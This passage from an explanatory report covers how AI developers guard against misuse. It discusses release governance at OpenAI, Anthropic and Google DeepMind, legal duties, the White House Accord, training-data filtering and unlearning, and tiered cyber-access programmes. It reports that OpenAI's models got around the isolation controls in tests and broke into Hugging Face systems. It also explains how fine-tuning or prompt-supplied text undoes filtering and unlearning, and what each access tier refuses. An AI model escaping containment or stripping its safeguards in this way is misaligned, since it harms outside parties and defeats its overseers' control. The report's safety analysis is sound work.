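| Enforcement | Reviews flags, and warns or bans users | Suspicious accounts | A reviewer closes one account and nobody looks for the others |
| Threat intelligence | Investigates the people behind the accounts | New methods of misuse | The findings stay in a case file and never reach the classifier's training data |
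| Security | Protects the model's weights, the logs and the test systems | A contained place to work | Someone steals the weights and gets around every other team |

According to the Frontier Model Forum, developers use threat modelling both to choose safeguards and to assess whether they work. If the threat model leaves out a kind of attacker, engineers build nothing against that attacker and testers don't notice the gap. The safeguards may then test well only because both teams worked from the same incomplete list of attackers.

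Which team matters most depends on the harm. OpenAI believes that monitoring after release is a better defence against influence operations than testing a model beforehand, and in 2025 it removed persuasion from its *Preparedness Framework*. For propaganda, then, the investigators are the main defence and the release decision matters much less. For biological weapons, the release decision is the main defence and investigators matter much less, because banning a user may come too late.

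Testers also depend on the security team, because a test of dangerous abilities needs containment that can withstand them. During internal cybersecurity tests in 2026, OpenAI's models got around the controls meant to isolate them and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* explains that the testers had reduced the safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. Nobody had told the models to attack Hugging Face, so this was an accident rather than misuse.

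Reports of incidents have to reach the teams that can fix the problem. Under OpenAI's incident plan, alerts can come from automated monitoring, employees, users, regulators and the press. Staff assess how serious the incident is, contain it and look for the root cause. A retrospective to record the lessons is optional, and it is probably the easiest step to skip when another incident is waiting.

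A default rule can help when two teams disagree. In August 2026 OpenAI began requiring that a flagged process on its research systems stop unless staff can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). This puts the burden of proof on the researchers who want to continue rather than on the security team. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. The same rule would work poorly for customers because most flags on ordinary traffic are false.

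### Sharing between companies

A user banned by one developer can open an account with another the same day, so developers share information about misuse. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and in March 2025 the Forum announced that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. Developers also warn each other directly, as Anthropic did after it found the dating-app fraud and the platform serving life scientists.

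A useful notice contains details that the recipient can search for in its own records, such as server addresses, payment clues and typical prompts. The same details make sharing difficult. Competition law restricts what rivals may agree on, and a joint list of banned customers could look like a collective refusal to serve them. Privacy law limits when a company may pass on personal data. A company may also be liable for the damage if it names an innocent person, which gives its lawyers a reason to keep notices vague.

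If companies automatically copied each other's bans, they would copy the mistakes too. Suppose a developer bans 1,000 accounts and 50 of the bans are wrong. If five other companies copy the list, those 50 people lose six services instead of one, even though none of the five has its own evidence against them. It is fairer for each company to treat another's notice as a lead and ban only after checking its own records. But checking takes time, and there may be nothing to check if a customer has zero data retention.

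### A release decision at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets out who decides whether a powerful model is safe to release. The central body is the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. A decision goes through these steps:

1. Staff run automated tests on the model and send the group a Capabilities Report.
2. The group decides whether the model has crossed a capability threshold. It can ask for deeper research first, such as expert red-teaming or a laboratory study.
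3. If the model has crossed one, staff write a Safeguards Report. It lists the ways severe harm could happen, the safeguard against each, the evidence that the safeguards work, and the risk that remains.
4. The group recommends release, asks for more evidence, or finds the safeguards insufficient and proposes stronger ones or a more limited release.
5. OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation.
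6. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decision, and the board can reverse it.

The advisory group has no veto. It is also supposed to keep its recommendations as targeted and undisruptive as possible while still reducing the risk. That is a sensible way to avoid pointless delays, but the instruction comes from the side that wants to launch. Employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, within limits for sensitive information, and can report suspected violations. For major releases, OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for the decision but not the group's recommendation, so outsiders may not learn when leadership overrules the group.

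On September 1, 2026, OpenAI announced that Astra had met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, the first of its models to do so. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in well-defended systems largely by itself if given suitable tools. Later that month, the company shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model fell short in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. Reuters reported the decision on September 28. A later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November.

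The decision shows that OpenAI was willing to delay a major product, but it is weaker evidence of how the company would respond to misuse risks, because the reported problem was the model's own behaviour, not what criminals might do with it. OpenAI was also revising its framework at the time. In August it had paused its largest planned training run of one kind while it strengthened safeguards and prepared the new version. The 2025 version lets OpenAI decide which safeguards are adequate for a model at the Critical level.

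Anthropic and Google DeepMind also keep the decision inside the company. Under the 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decided together. Before going ahead, they had to share the decision and the evidence with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects some of Anthropic's directors and has no financial stake in the company. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced that version with one that drops its commitment to pause unilaterally and relies more on regular public risk reports.

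The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* requires a corporate governance body to find the safety case adequate before a model that has reached what the company calls a critical capability level becomes generally available. This looks stricter than OpenAI's arrangement, because the reviewers approve the release instead of advising on it. But the framework names no individual responsible for the decision, and the body is part of the company too.

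### The conflict of interest

A developer earns money from releasing a model, while most of the damage from misuse falls on other people. If it considers only its own finances, it will release when

B > s · p · D,

where B is what it gains by releasing now, p is the chance of a disaster, D is the damage, and s is the share of the damage that the developer would pay for. Suppose that releasing now instead of in three months is worth $300 million to the company and another $100 million to its users, and carries a 1% chance of a $50 billion disaster. The expected damage is $500 million, so on these invented numbers the release does more harm than good. But if the company would pay for only a tenth of the damage, its own expected loss is $50 million, and it comes out $250 million ahead.

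People who run AI companies may care about more than money, and a disaster could ruin a company's reputation. The financial incentive can also lead to too much blocking, because a developer loses little revenue by refusing a small group such as virologists, even if their research is valuable to everyone else. Whether the company blocks too much or too little, it makes the decision, and most of the people affected have no say.

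Internal warnings are supposed to correct for this. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) recounts a September 2026 New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed such warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If the report is right, the employees who saw the danger did pass it on, but executives failed to act on their warnings.

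Competition makes the problem worse. OpenAI's framework lets the company lower its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection. The company must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the rival. These conditions do limit OpenAI, and the public announcement is probably the most useful of them, but OpenAI itself judges the risk.

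### What outsiders may see and stop

Britain's AI Security Institute tests models by agreement with their developers and has no legal power to block a release. In a brief test of Fable 5, it made progress towards a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic launched the model anyway. The US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. It also relies on voluntary agreements and concentrates on national security risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Each body's access to a model, including how early it gets that access, depends on what the developer agrees to.

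In June 2026 the US government restricted Fable 5 with an export-control order, acting under trade law rather than through the testing institute. OpenAI now wants governments to strengthen public institutions so that they can evaluate models before release. These evaluations would have more force if the institute could also delay a launch when it had too little time or access to finish testing.

Private testers' access usually depends on their contracts. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI brings in outside evaluators if it decides that a release warrants it and suitable testers are available. In November 2026 it went further and began a pilot in which four organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, evaluate its models' alignment and its safeguards and monitoring. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the pilot includes a secure workspace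 at the company, discussions with employees, and procedures for disputes, conflicts of interest and publication.

Working inside the company should help assessors notice problems that an outsider with ordinary access would miss, such as flags that nobody reviews. It may also make them more dependent on the company, which is presumably why the arrangement includes cooling-off periods and conflict-of-interest disclosures. OpenAI's leadership still decides whether to release the model. The assessors influence that decision mainly through what they can publish and how awkward it would be to launch against their advice.

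### Duties in law

Since 2025, lawmakers have turned some of these voluntary practices into legal requirements, mostly for the largest developers. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describe the next two laws to take effect.

| Rules | Start | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Duties since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 | Assess and reduce systemic risks, and report serious incidents. Companies that sign the code accept detailed procedures, including outside evaluation in many cases |
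| California SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and protect whistleblowers |
| New York RAISE Act | January 1, 2027 | Publish a safety framework, and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Duties similar to New York's, plus annual independent audits from 2028, the first that any US state has required |

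None of these laws requires a developer to get a government's approval before releasing a model. They require the company to write down how it manages severe risks and expose it to penalties if it breaks the rules. In New York the fine for a first violation is at most $1 million, a small fraction of the $300 million at stake in the invented release above. The EU can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, which is a much stronger deterrent for a company with billions in revenue.

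Legal duties also change who is accountable. OpenAI has made OpenAI OpCo LLC responsible for complying with California's law and OpenAI Ireland Limited, whose board oversees the risks there, responsible in Europe. OpenAI promises to review its *Frontier Governance Framework* at least once a year and to publish the reasons for important changes within 30 days. It still writes the framework, but having to explain these changes publicly will make it harder to weaken a rule quietly.

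OpenAI decides every six months whether to update the safety reports for its most capable models in Europe. It can skip an update if the model's abilities haven't materially changed, if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the code, or if OpenAI plans to release a more capable model within a month. The last exception avoids paperwork about a model that is about to be replaced. People may keep using the old model for months, though, and its report could become outdated in that time.

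Incident reports cover only a small part of misuse. Under California's law, critical safety incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines with much the same threshold as OpenAI's framework (more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage). They also include certain cases in which someone steals a model's weights or the developer loses control of the model. The dating-app fraud and the surveillance platform in Mali would not qualify. For misuse of that kind, the public depends on what developers choose to publish in their threat reports.

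### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the Trump administration's name for AI. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, it calls for four layers of control:

- Technical controls monitor a model's abilities and behaviour in training and in use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks.
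- An internal team checks that the controls work and that staff fix any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company acts.

The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements. President Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. His adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start".

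The original text had no dates, but on December 3 the companies agreed on deadlines with the administration's AI task force. Each company must form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls by December 31, 2026. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by January 31, 2027. The companies also "aim" to have a board committee meet by then to review compliance, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

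The December announcement concentrated on keeping models from accessing computer systems in unexpected ways, in response to that year's accidents. A company could prevent such access and still have weak defences against misuse, for example by a fraudster who uses the model's ordinary functions. The accord's wording on biological and chemical threats is broader, but the companies will write their own minimum standards.

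The order of the deadlines is also awkward. Each company must hire its auditor a month before the standards are due, so the auditor may start with no agreed standard to check against. Starting early could be useful if the auditor helps expose weak standards before the company adopts them. But the auditors have no deadline for finishing, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, and they report to a committee of the company's own board.

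## Keeping a dangerous capability out of a model

Audits, classifiers and investigations are safeguards for models that already have a dangerous ability, and they are needed for as long as anyone uses those models. A developer could avoid some of that work by building a model that lacks the ability. The case for this is strongest with open-weight models, because users can remove their classifiers and refusals. The only protection left is then the model's lack of dangerous knowledge, which lasts only until someone trains the model on the missing information.

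A developer can leave dangerous material out of the training data, confine what the model learns from that material to parts of the model that can be deleted, or try to train the knowledge out of a finished model. It can also put off training a stronger model.

### Filtering the training data

Most of the information in a language model comes from pretraining, in which the model is trained to predict the next word across a huge collection of text. If the collection contains nothing on a subject, the model should contain little information about it. The hard part is finding the relevant texts among hundreds of millions of documents without the expense of running a large model on all of them.

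In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) built a two-stage filter to remove weapons-related biology from training data. A language model extracted telling terms from about 24,000 documents on the subject, and a simple program searched the training data for them. More than 90% of the training documents contained too few of the terms to need further checking. A small classifier, trained partly on expert-labelled examples, checked the rest and removed those it classed as hazardous. The classifier used less than 1% as much computing as training the main model.

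The researchers then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on all the data and some on filtered data. The strictest filter removed every document that the term list had flagged, about 8% of the main collection, without using the classifier. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that this filter caught 98% of the hazardous documents, but only 44% of what it removed was hazardous.

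Although filtering removed so much harmless text, the filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on tests of general knowledge and common sense. On hazardous biology, they did no better than chance when they had to assess each possible answer separately. Ordinary multiple-choice scores are less reliable, because always picking the longest answer gets 46% of the original four-choice test right. The study can't show what a leading model would lose from the same filtering, because these models were weak for their size and O'Brien and colleagues never trained them to work as chatbots.

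Removing whole documents from the training data discards a lot of harmless text when the dangerous part is only a few lines long. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens instead, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. With document filtering, it did only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/30 of the compute. The token-filtered model scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions and became slightly worse at biology, a neighbouring subject.

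Rathi and Radford also tested the common worry that a model must understand a danger to refuse to help with it. After the same refusal training, the token-filtered model refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered one, with no notable rise in refusals of other questions. It seems to be enough for the model to recognise that a subject is unfamiliar.

Several large developers say they filter their training data, but O'Brien and colleagues found in 2025 that none had published precise details of what they removed or how they checked the result. Developers may also filter for reasons unrelated to dangerous capabilities. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes filters for duplicates, personal data and sexual content, and leaves filters tailored to individual harms for later.

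### Putting the knowledge back

Someone who has a model's weights can train it further on the missing material, a process called fine-tuning. O'Brien and colleagues attacked their own models this way, using 305 million tokens of text on hazardous biology over 10,000 steps (a step is one small adjustment of the weights). Earlier protections for open-weight models had failed within a few hundred steps.

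O'Brien and colleagues describe the filtered models as resistant throughout the experiment. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, cite the same experiment as evidence that up to 10,000 training steps restore the lost performance. This disagreement would matter little to an attacker, because that much training is cheap. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one such run takes about 10 hours on a single high-end chip and costs $50.

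Suitable text may cost far more than the computing. The collection used in the attack already existed, but its makers had spent over $200,000 on it and the accompanying tests. O'Brien and colleagues think gathering good material for a real attack could cost tens of thousands of dollars and require experts. That would stop many people, but a single person who succeeded could publish the retrained model for everyone else to download.

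Maiwald and colleagues studied protein language models, which learn from protein sequences instead of sentences and can predict how a mutation will affect a protein. Developers usually release such models with open weights. The researchers trained versions with up to 3 billion parameters on data that excluded viral proteins. In the largest, the correlation between predicted and measured effects of mutations fell by 0.124 for viral proteins and hardly changed for others. Most of the loss came from retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, and there was almost none for influenza's family.

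Fine-tuning on the missing sequences, most of them public, then restored nearly all of the lost performance for less than $80. The cost rose with the size of the model, so it could become an obstacle for much larger ones. The models also learned little about one family of viruses from the others, which Maiwald and colleagues find encouraging. If databases restricted access to sequences from the most dangerous families, an attacker couldn't easily use sequences from other families instead.

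A user can also supply the missing knowledge in the prompt, without any training. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model write 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models answered well when they could read the relevant abstract, and an agent with web search could find the paper itself. O'Brien and colleagues reply that anyone who can search for a paper needs the model less. That is true of single facts, but a capable model might still explain a paper, or combine several, for a novice who couldn't do so alone. The developer of a hosted model can make use of the same weakness by keeping the knowledge out of the model and letting only trusted users connect it to a specialist library.

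### Confining knowledge to removable parts

Filtering hazardous documents out of the training data withholds their knowledge from all users, including vaccine researchers, and a developer who wants a version for those researchers has to train it separately. Filtering also depends on accurate labels, since the model learns from every hazardous document the filter misses.

Shilov and colleagues tried to solve both problems by reserving a small part of the network for the dangerous subject. Training on text labelled dangerous changes only the reserved part, which is turned off for text labelled harmless. Text with no clear label can change any part of the network. After training, the developer sets the reserved parameters to zero.

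Unlabelled dangerous text also mostly changes the reserved part of the model, because that part has already begun to specialise. Deleting that part therefore removes much of what the labels missed. Shilov and colleagues tested the method on a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia, with biology as the subject to remove. The method removed more biology than filtering did when other knowledge was kept at the same level. Learning everything else took about 6% more computation.

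Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended the idea to several subjects at once. Each affected layer of their network computes

h_out = Σ mᵢEᵢ(h_in),

where h_in and h_out are the numbers entering and leaving the layer, E₁ is the general-purpose part, each other Eᵢ is a module for one subject, and mᵢ is 1 if that part is on and 0 if it is off. A model with 800 million parameters had modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. Four modules can be on or off in 16 combinations, so one training run yields 16 versions of the model, where filtering would need 16 runs. With a module off, the model was about as poor at the subject as one that had never seen the material.

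The developer would delete the risky modules before publishing an open-weight model. For a hosted model, it could switch them on only for approved users.

The method is not yet ready for either use. Roland and colleagues tested resistance to retraining with only about half a million tokens, roughly one 600th of what O'Brien and colleagues used, and they expect a larger attack to restore part of the knowledge. The gap between the reduced model and a full one widened as model size increased from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, but the larger reduced models were still better at the removed subjects than the smaller ones. How to train such a model to follow instructions remains an open question. Anthropic, which took part in the research, has not applied the method to its production models.

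### Training knowledge out of a finished model

A developer that discovers the problem after training can try unlearning, which is further training meant to remove particular knowledge. It costs far less than starting again. A well-known method, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), adjusts the model to minimise

L = ‖h(x_d) − c·u‖² + α‖h(x_s) − h₀(x_s)‖²,

where x_d is dangerous text, x_s is safe text, h gives the activations in one layer of the model being adjusted, and h₀ gives those of the original model. The direction u is random and fixed, c sets how far to push, and α sets how much the second term counts. The first term drives the model's internal response to dangerous text towards noise, and the second keeps its response to safe text as it was.

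A model can satisfy the formula without losing the facts. A small change that scrambles the response is enough, and the weights that store the knowledge can stay much as they were. An attacker then only has to undo the scrambling, which takes less training than teaching the model the subject from scratch. *Faithful Dual-constrained Erasure for Robust LLM Safety Alignment* (2026) similarly concludes that models learn to suppress the knowledge instead of erasing it. Its method limits which changes unlearning may make, to prevent this shortcut. It clearly beat earlier unlearning methods, though those set a low standard.

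Knowledge can even come back by accident. O'Brien and colleagues tested circuit breaking, a related technique that also scrambles a model's response to harmful text, and found that it quickly stopped working when they fine-tuned the model on ordinary Wikipedia articles. A company that fine-tuned such a model on its own documents could therefore undo the protection without meaning to. The Wikipedia fine-tuning taught the filtered models nothing about hazardous biology.

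| Study | Largest model in the retraining test | Subject removed | Resistance to retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion parameters | Biology related to weapons | Over ten times that of the best methods applied after training |
| Shilov and colleagues | 254 million | Biology | 92 million tokens to relearn it after deleting the reserved part, 85 to 92 million after filtering, 13 million after RMU |
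| Rathi and Radford | 1.8 billion | Medicine | Token removal took 13 times as many tokens to undo as RMU, document filtering 1.5 times |
| Maiwald and colleagues | 3 billion | Viral proteins | Under $80 of computing after filtering |
| Roland and colleagues | 5 billion | Virology | Held up well against half a million tokens; no larger attack tested |

Filtering outperforms unlearning in every direct comparison here, but by widely varying margins. In Rathi and Radford's largest models, filtering by document was only slightly harder to undo than the unlearning method RMU.

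Unlike filtering, circuit breaking hindered models from using hazardous text supplied in the prompt. Models with both protections held up best overall. But an attacker who fine-tuned the model and supplied the text defeated every combination O'Brien and colleagues tried.

### Hacking and other broad skills

All these methods assume that the dangerous ability comes from identifiable material. This is reasonable for virology, where much of the relevant knowledge consists of precise facts in a small share of documents, but it fails for behaviours such as abusive language. O'Brien and colleagues note that filtering out toxic text has sometimes made models easier to attack, and suspect that toxic behaviour doesn't depend on precise knowledge. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise finds that filtering seems to work better on broad domains of knowledge than on narrower behaviours.

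Hacking is the most important capability that is hard to keep out of a model. Finding a flaw in a program requires understanding what the program does, and exploiting the flaw usually means writing more code. A filter can remove published attacks from the training data, but a model that programs well can invent new ones. Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) argue in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* that the main source of cyber risk is general reasoning and coding ability, which filtering doesn't remove. An agent can also look up information that was left out of its training data.

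Anthropic's Mythos Preview model took complete control of ten fully patched programs in a test where two earlier models had managed none. Anthropic says that it did not explicitly train the model to do this, and that the ability came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy.

The company has since tried to limit other models' cyber abilities. It experimented with reducing them in Claude Opus 4.7 during training, ITPro reported, and avoided training Opus 5 directly on offensive tasks, according to SecurityWeek. Opus 5 still surpassed its predecessor, Opus 4.8, in cybersecurity. It found vulnerabilities 79.4% of the time in one set of tests, compared with 80% for Mythos 5, but built working exploits in only 4 challenges, compared with 13 for Mythos 5, according to Quartz (2026).

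This looks like a good compromise, since defenders mostly need to find flaws and attackers need to exploit them. But the restraint may not have produced the gap. Anthropic didn't explicitly train Mythos Preview to hack either, so the Mythos models may be more capable in general. In that case, the next general-purpose model could close the gap without any training in hacking.

Zhuo and colleagues instead want developers to train agents to attack. They expect criminals to use cheap agents against thousands of small targets that were never worth a human hacker's time, and to profit even if most attempts fail. Defenders would need to know which flaws such agents can exploit. The researchers propose training attacking agents on cyber ranges, which are isolated copies of real systems where it is clear whether an attack worked. Developers would grade each version by ability, restrict it accordingly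 and log everything it does. They would then use its discoveries to repair flaws and to build separate agents that only detect and fix them.

Zhuo and colleagues consider the objections that criminals may not adopt such agents and that AI progress may stall. Both have weakened since the paper appeared in February 2026. Anthropic has documented hundreds of banned accounts that used its models to develop malware. In August, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had critical cyber capabilities, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

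Containment is the harder problem. Zhuo and colleagues' plan relies on keeping the strongest agents inside a cyber range and away from criminals, yet they also argue that access controls fail once models become widely available. OpenAI's containment failed five months later, in the Hugging Face incident. Defenders probably need some agents that can attack, which is a reason to train a few under tight security but doesn't justify releasing the skill to everyone. That need has little bearing on virology, where filtering could remove specialist facts that most users never need.

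### Delaying a stronger model

If a dangerous ability comes from general skill, a developer can delay it by not training the more capable model yet. This requires no labels or list of dangerous subjects, but it also delays everything else the model would have been useful for.

OpenAI did this in August 2026. The main prompt was the behavior of its own models, not misuse by its users. In the Hugging Face incident in July, those models reached outside systems during tests. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives a second reason, early evidence that Astra might meet the Critical threshold. Astra had no part in the break-in, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI called the new safeguards "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically" but said the incident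 had made them more urgent.

The pause covered reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and a scoring system rewards the attempts that go well. OpenAI stopped this training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release while it strengthened the isolation of its research systems and extended its monitoring. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer, and meanwhile ran smaller ones to check how the models behaved and whether the safeguards worked. When OpenAI announced the pause on August 18, many other jobs involving Astra were also waiting to move to more secure systems, with safety research due to move first.

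According to Fortune, this was the first time OpenAI had paused any part of its development over safety concerns. The pause was limited because smaller training runs continued and OpenAI set its own conditions for resuming. Other developers were not obliged to pause. Anthropic said its guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might require such a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

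The delay did keep a stronger hacking ability from the public for a while, which limits misuse whatever the motive.

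## Restricting who may use a capability

After training a stronger model, a developer can still decide who uses it. It can keep the model to itself, give it to a few chosen partners, or release it to everyone with some abilities blocked. It can also unblock those abilities for people who prove who they are and why they need them. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI turned to these arrangements mainly because their models had become very good at finding and exploiting software flaws.

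### From Mythos Preview to Gemini 4 Argon

In April 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Mythos Preview was too dangerous to release widely. Fortune (2026) repeated a report that the company had privately warned senior officials the model made large-scale cyberattacks much more likely that year. Only about 40 organisations got access, according to Axios. They received it through Project Glasswing, which Anthropic set up for organisations that secure the world's most critical software. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes the aim as giving defenders time to fix flaws before similar models reached the public or malicious actors.

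OpenAI, by contrast, released GPT‑5.5, a model of similar skill, to everyone. It relied on refusals and classifiers to block attacks, and offered vetted defenders versions with fewer restrictions. Britain's AI Security Institute tested Mythos and GPT‑5.5 on a simulated 32-step attack against a corporate network. Mythos completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 runs and GPT‑5.5 in 2 of 10, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI opens GPT-5.5-Cyber to vetted security researchers*. Ten runs are too few to show which model is better.

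CyberScoop's *Anthropic expanding access to Project Glasswing* reported that Anthropic added about 150 organisations in 15 countries to Glasswing in early June. Anthropic wrote at the time that a general release required safeguards that were both strong and precise, and that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards robust enough. About a week later, it was able to release Fable 5 to the public because it accepted imprecise classifiers.

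Anthropic gave Mythos 5 to partners who already had Mythos Preview (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*). Because Mythos 5 is Fable 5 with fewer safeguards, Anthropic could later give a user more access without training a new model. A government order soon interrupted access to Mythos 5, which Anthropic restored first to a set of US organisations.

On September 1 OpenAI said it would soon release Astra broadly but limit its most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers. It acknowledged that this would stop some agencies and businesses from doing legitimate security work, according to Fried (2026), in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*. OpenAI also warned that Astra's safeguards might interrupt tasks unrelated to security. On September 30 Google went further and withheld its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon,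 from the public for the time being, as Digital Journal reported in *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

On November 5, OpenAI introduced *GPT‑6 Cyber*, a security version of Astra, first to selected customers in its top access tier. OpenAI rates the model's cyber abilities as Critical. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) reports that in OpenAI's tests the model produced working exploits for 948 Linux vulnerabilities, compared with 166 for GPT‑5.6 Sol. Anthropic followed the same month with *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Vetted organisations can get it through one programme for cybersecurity and another for the life sciences. Everyone else can use the same underlying model as Fable 5.2, with its safeguards on.

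### How a trusted access programme works

OpenAI now calls its cyber programme Daybreak. It has a standard level for everyone and two tiers that require approval, Daybreak Blue for common defensive work and Daybreak Red for advanced testing. OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* and the company's help pages describe the process for an organisation:

1. An administrator applies, describing the organisation, its security skills and the defensive work it wants to do.
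2. Persona, an identity-checking service, verifies the business. OpenAI then decides whether the applicant is suitable and for which tier. A contract or purchase does not guarantee approval.
3. The organisation secures its accounts. For Red it must enforce single sign-on, and for GPT‑6 Cyber it must normally list the network addresses from which its requests will come.
4. An administrator turns on access for particular staff or projects, because approval alone changes nothing. Someone using Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, must also flip a switch that is off by default.
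5. Staff may test only systems that the organisation owns or has explicit permission to test. They may not resell access or build it into a product for customers, and some requests stay blocked even in Red.
6. Monitoring continues. Projects that use GPT‑6 Cyber with zero data retention generally have to set up Private Safety Processing, so that OpenAI still gets warning signals.

Individuals can apply only for Blue. They must be at least 18, prove their identity and sign in with a hardware security key, a small device that a fake sign-in page cannot copy.

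Under its rules, Anthropic can review, narrow or withdraw access at any time, at its sole discretion, if it sees activity that violates its policies. Serving customers without permission is also grounds for withdrawing access.

### The same job at three tiers

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (May 2026) showed how the company's three access tiers at the time handled a task involving a published flaw in React, a widely used toolkit for building websites. The flaw lets an attacker run commands on someone else's server. A defender who has just repaired a server may want a working exploit to confirm that the repair holds.

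| Tier | Request | Response |
|---|---|---|
| GPT‑5.5, open to everyone | Write a working exploit for the flaw | Refuses, and offers safer help such as a scanner for affected versions |
| GPT‑5.5 with trusted access | The same | Writes the exploit and a deliberately vulnerable server to try it on |
| GPT‑5.5 with trusted access | Run the exploit against a named live website | Refuses, and offers to help find and update affected software |
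| GPT‑5.5‑Cyber | The same | Builds the attack, breaks into a test server and reports what system it runs |

In the last request, the user named a website but gave no evidence of being allowed to attack it. OpenAI relies on having vetted the user beforehand, so it has to tell the technician from the intruder when they apply for access rather than during the conversation.

GPT‑5.5‑Cyber was not meant to be much more skilled than GPT‑5.5, only more willing. Its successor, GPT‑5.6‑Cyber, also had extra training in finding flaws and exploiting them. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) gives the share of advanced requests, such as getting around a login or gaining extra privileges, that each version completed:

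| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT‑5.6 Sol, standard | 1.5% |
| GPT‑5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT‑5.5‑Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT‑5.6‑Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Blue access made almost no difference on these requests. It removed the outer classifiers, but the model still refused the riskier tasks because of its training. A penetration tester with Blue access would therefore still get refusals on much of the job.

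One of OpenAI's examples was a request for a tool to get past the Mac's password store and decrypt the cookies saved by the Chrome browser. Only GPT‑5.6‑Cyber complied. Cookies often keep people signed in, so a thief who copies them may not need a password. In May OpenAI had listed credential theft among the activities its safeguards would still block. A tester might need the tool to show a client what an intruder could steal, but the model can do little to verify that the client gave permission.

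OpenAI also moves abilities up a tier as its models improve. Blue users get fewer refusals from GPT‑6 Sol, but they have only the same access as the general public on GPT‑6.2 Sol and GPT‑6.2 Astra. They need Red for anything more on those models, and even Red customers need separate approval for GPT‑6 Cyber. This limits the strongest abilities to fewer people, but a defender who passed the checks in August may get less from that approval with each new model.

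### Anthropic's two programmes

Since October, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has also had tiers, which cover its Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work it allows | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming that flaws are real | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids and interbank transfers |
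| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Approved users | No default limit for an organisation | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
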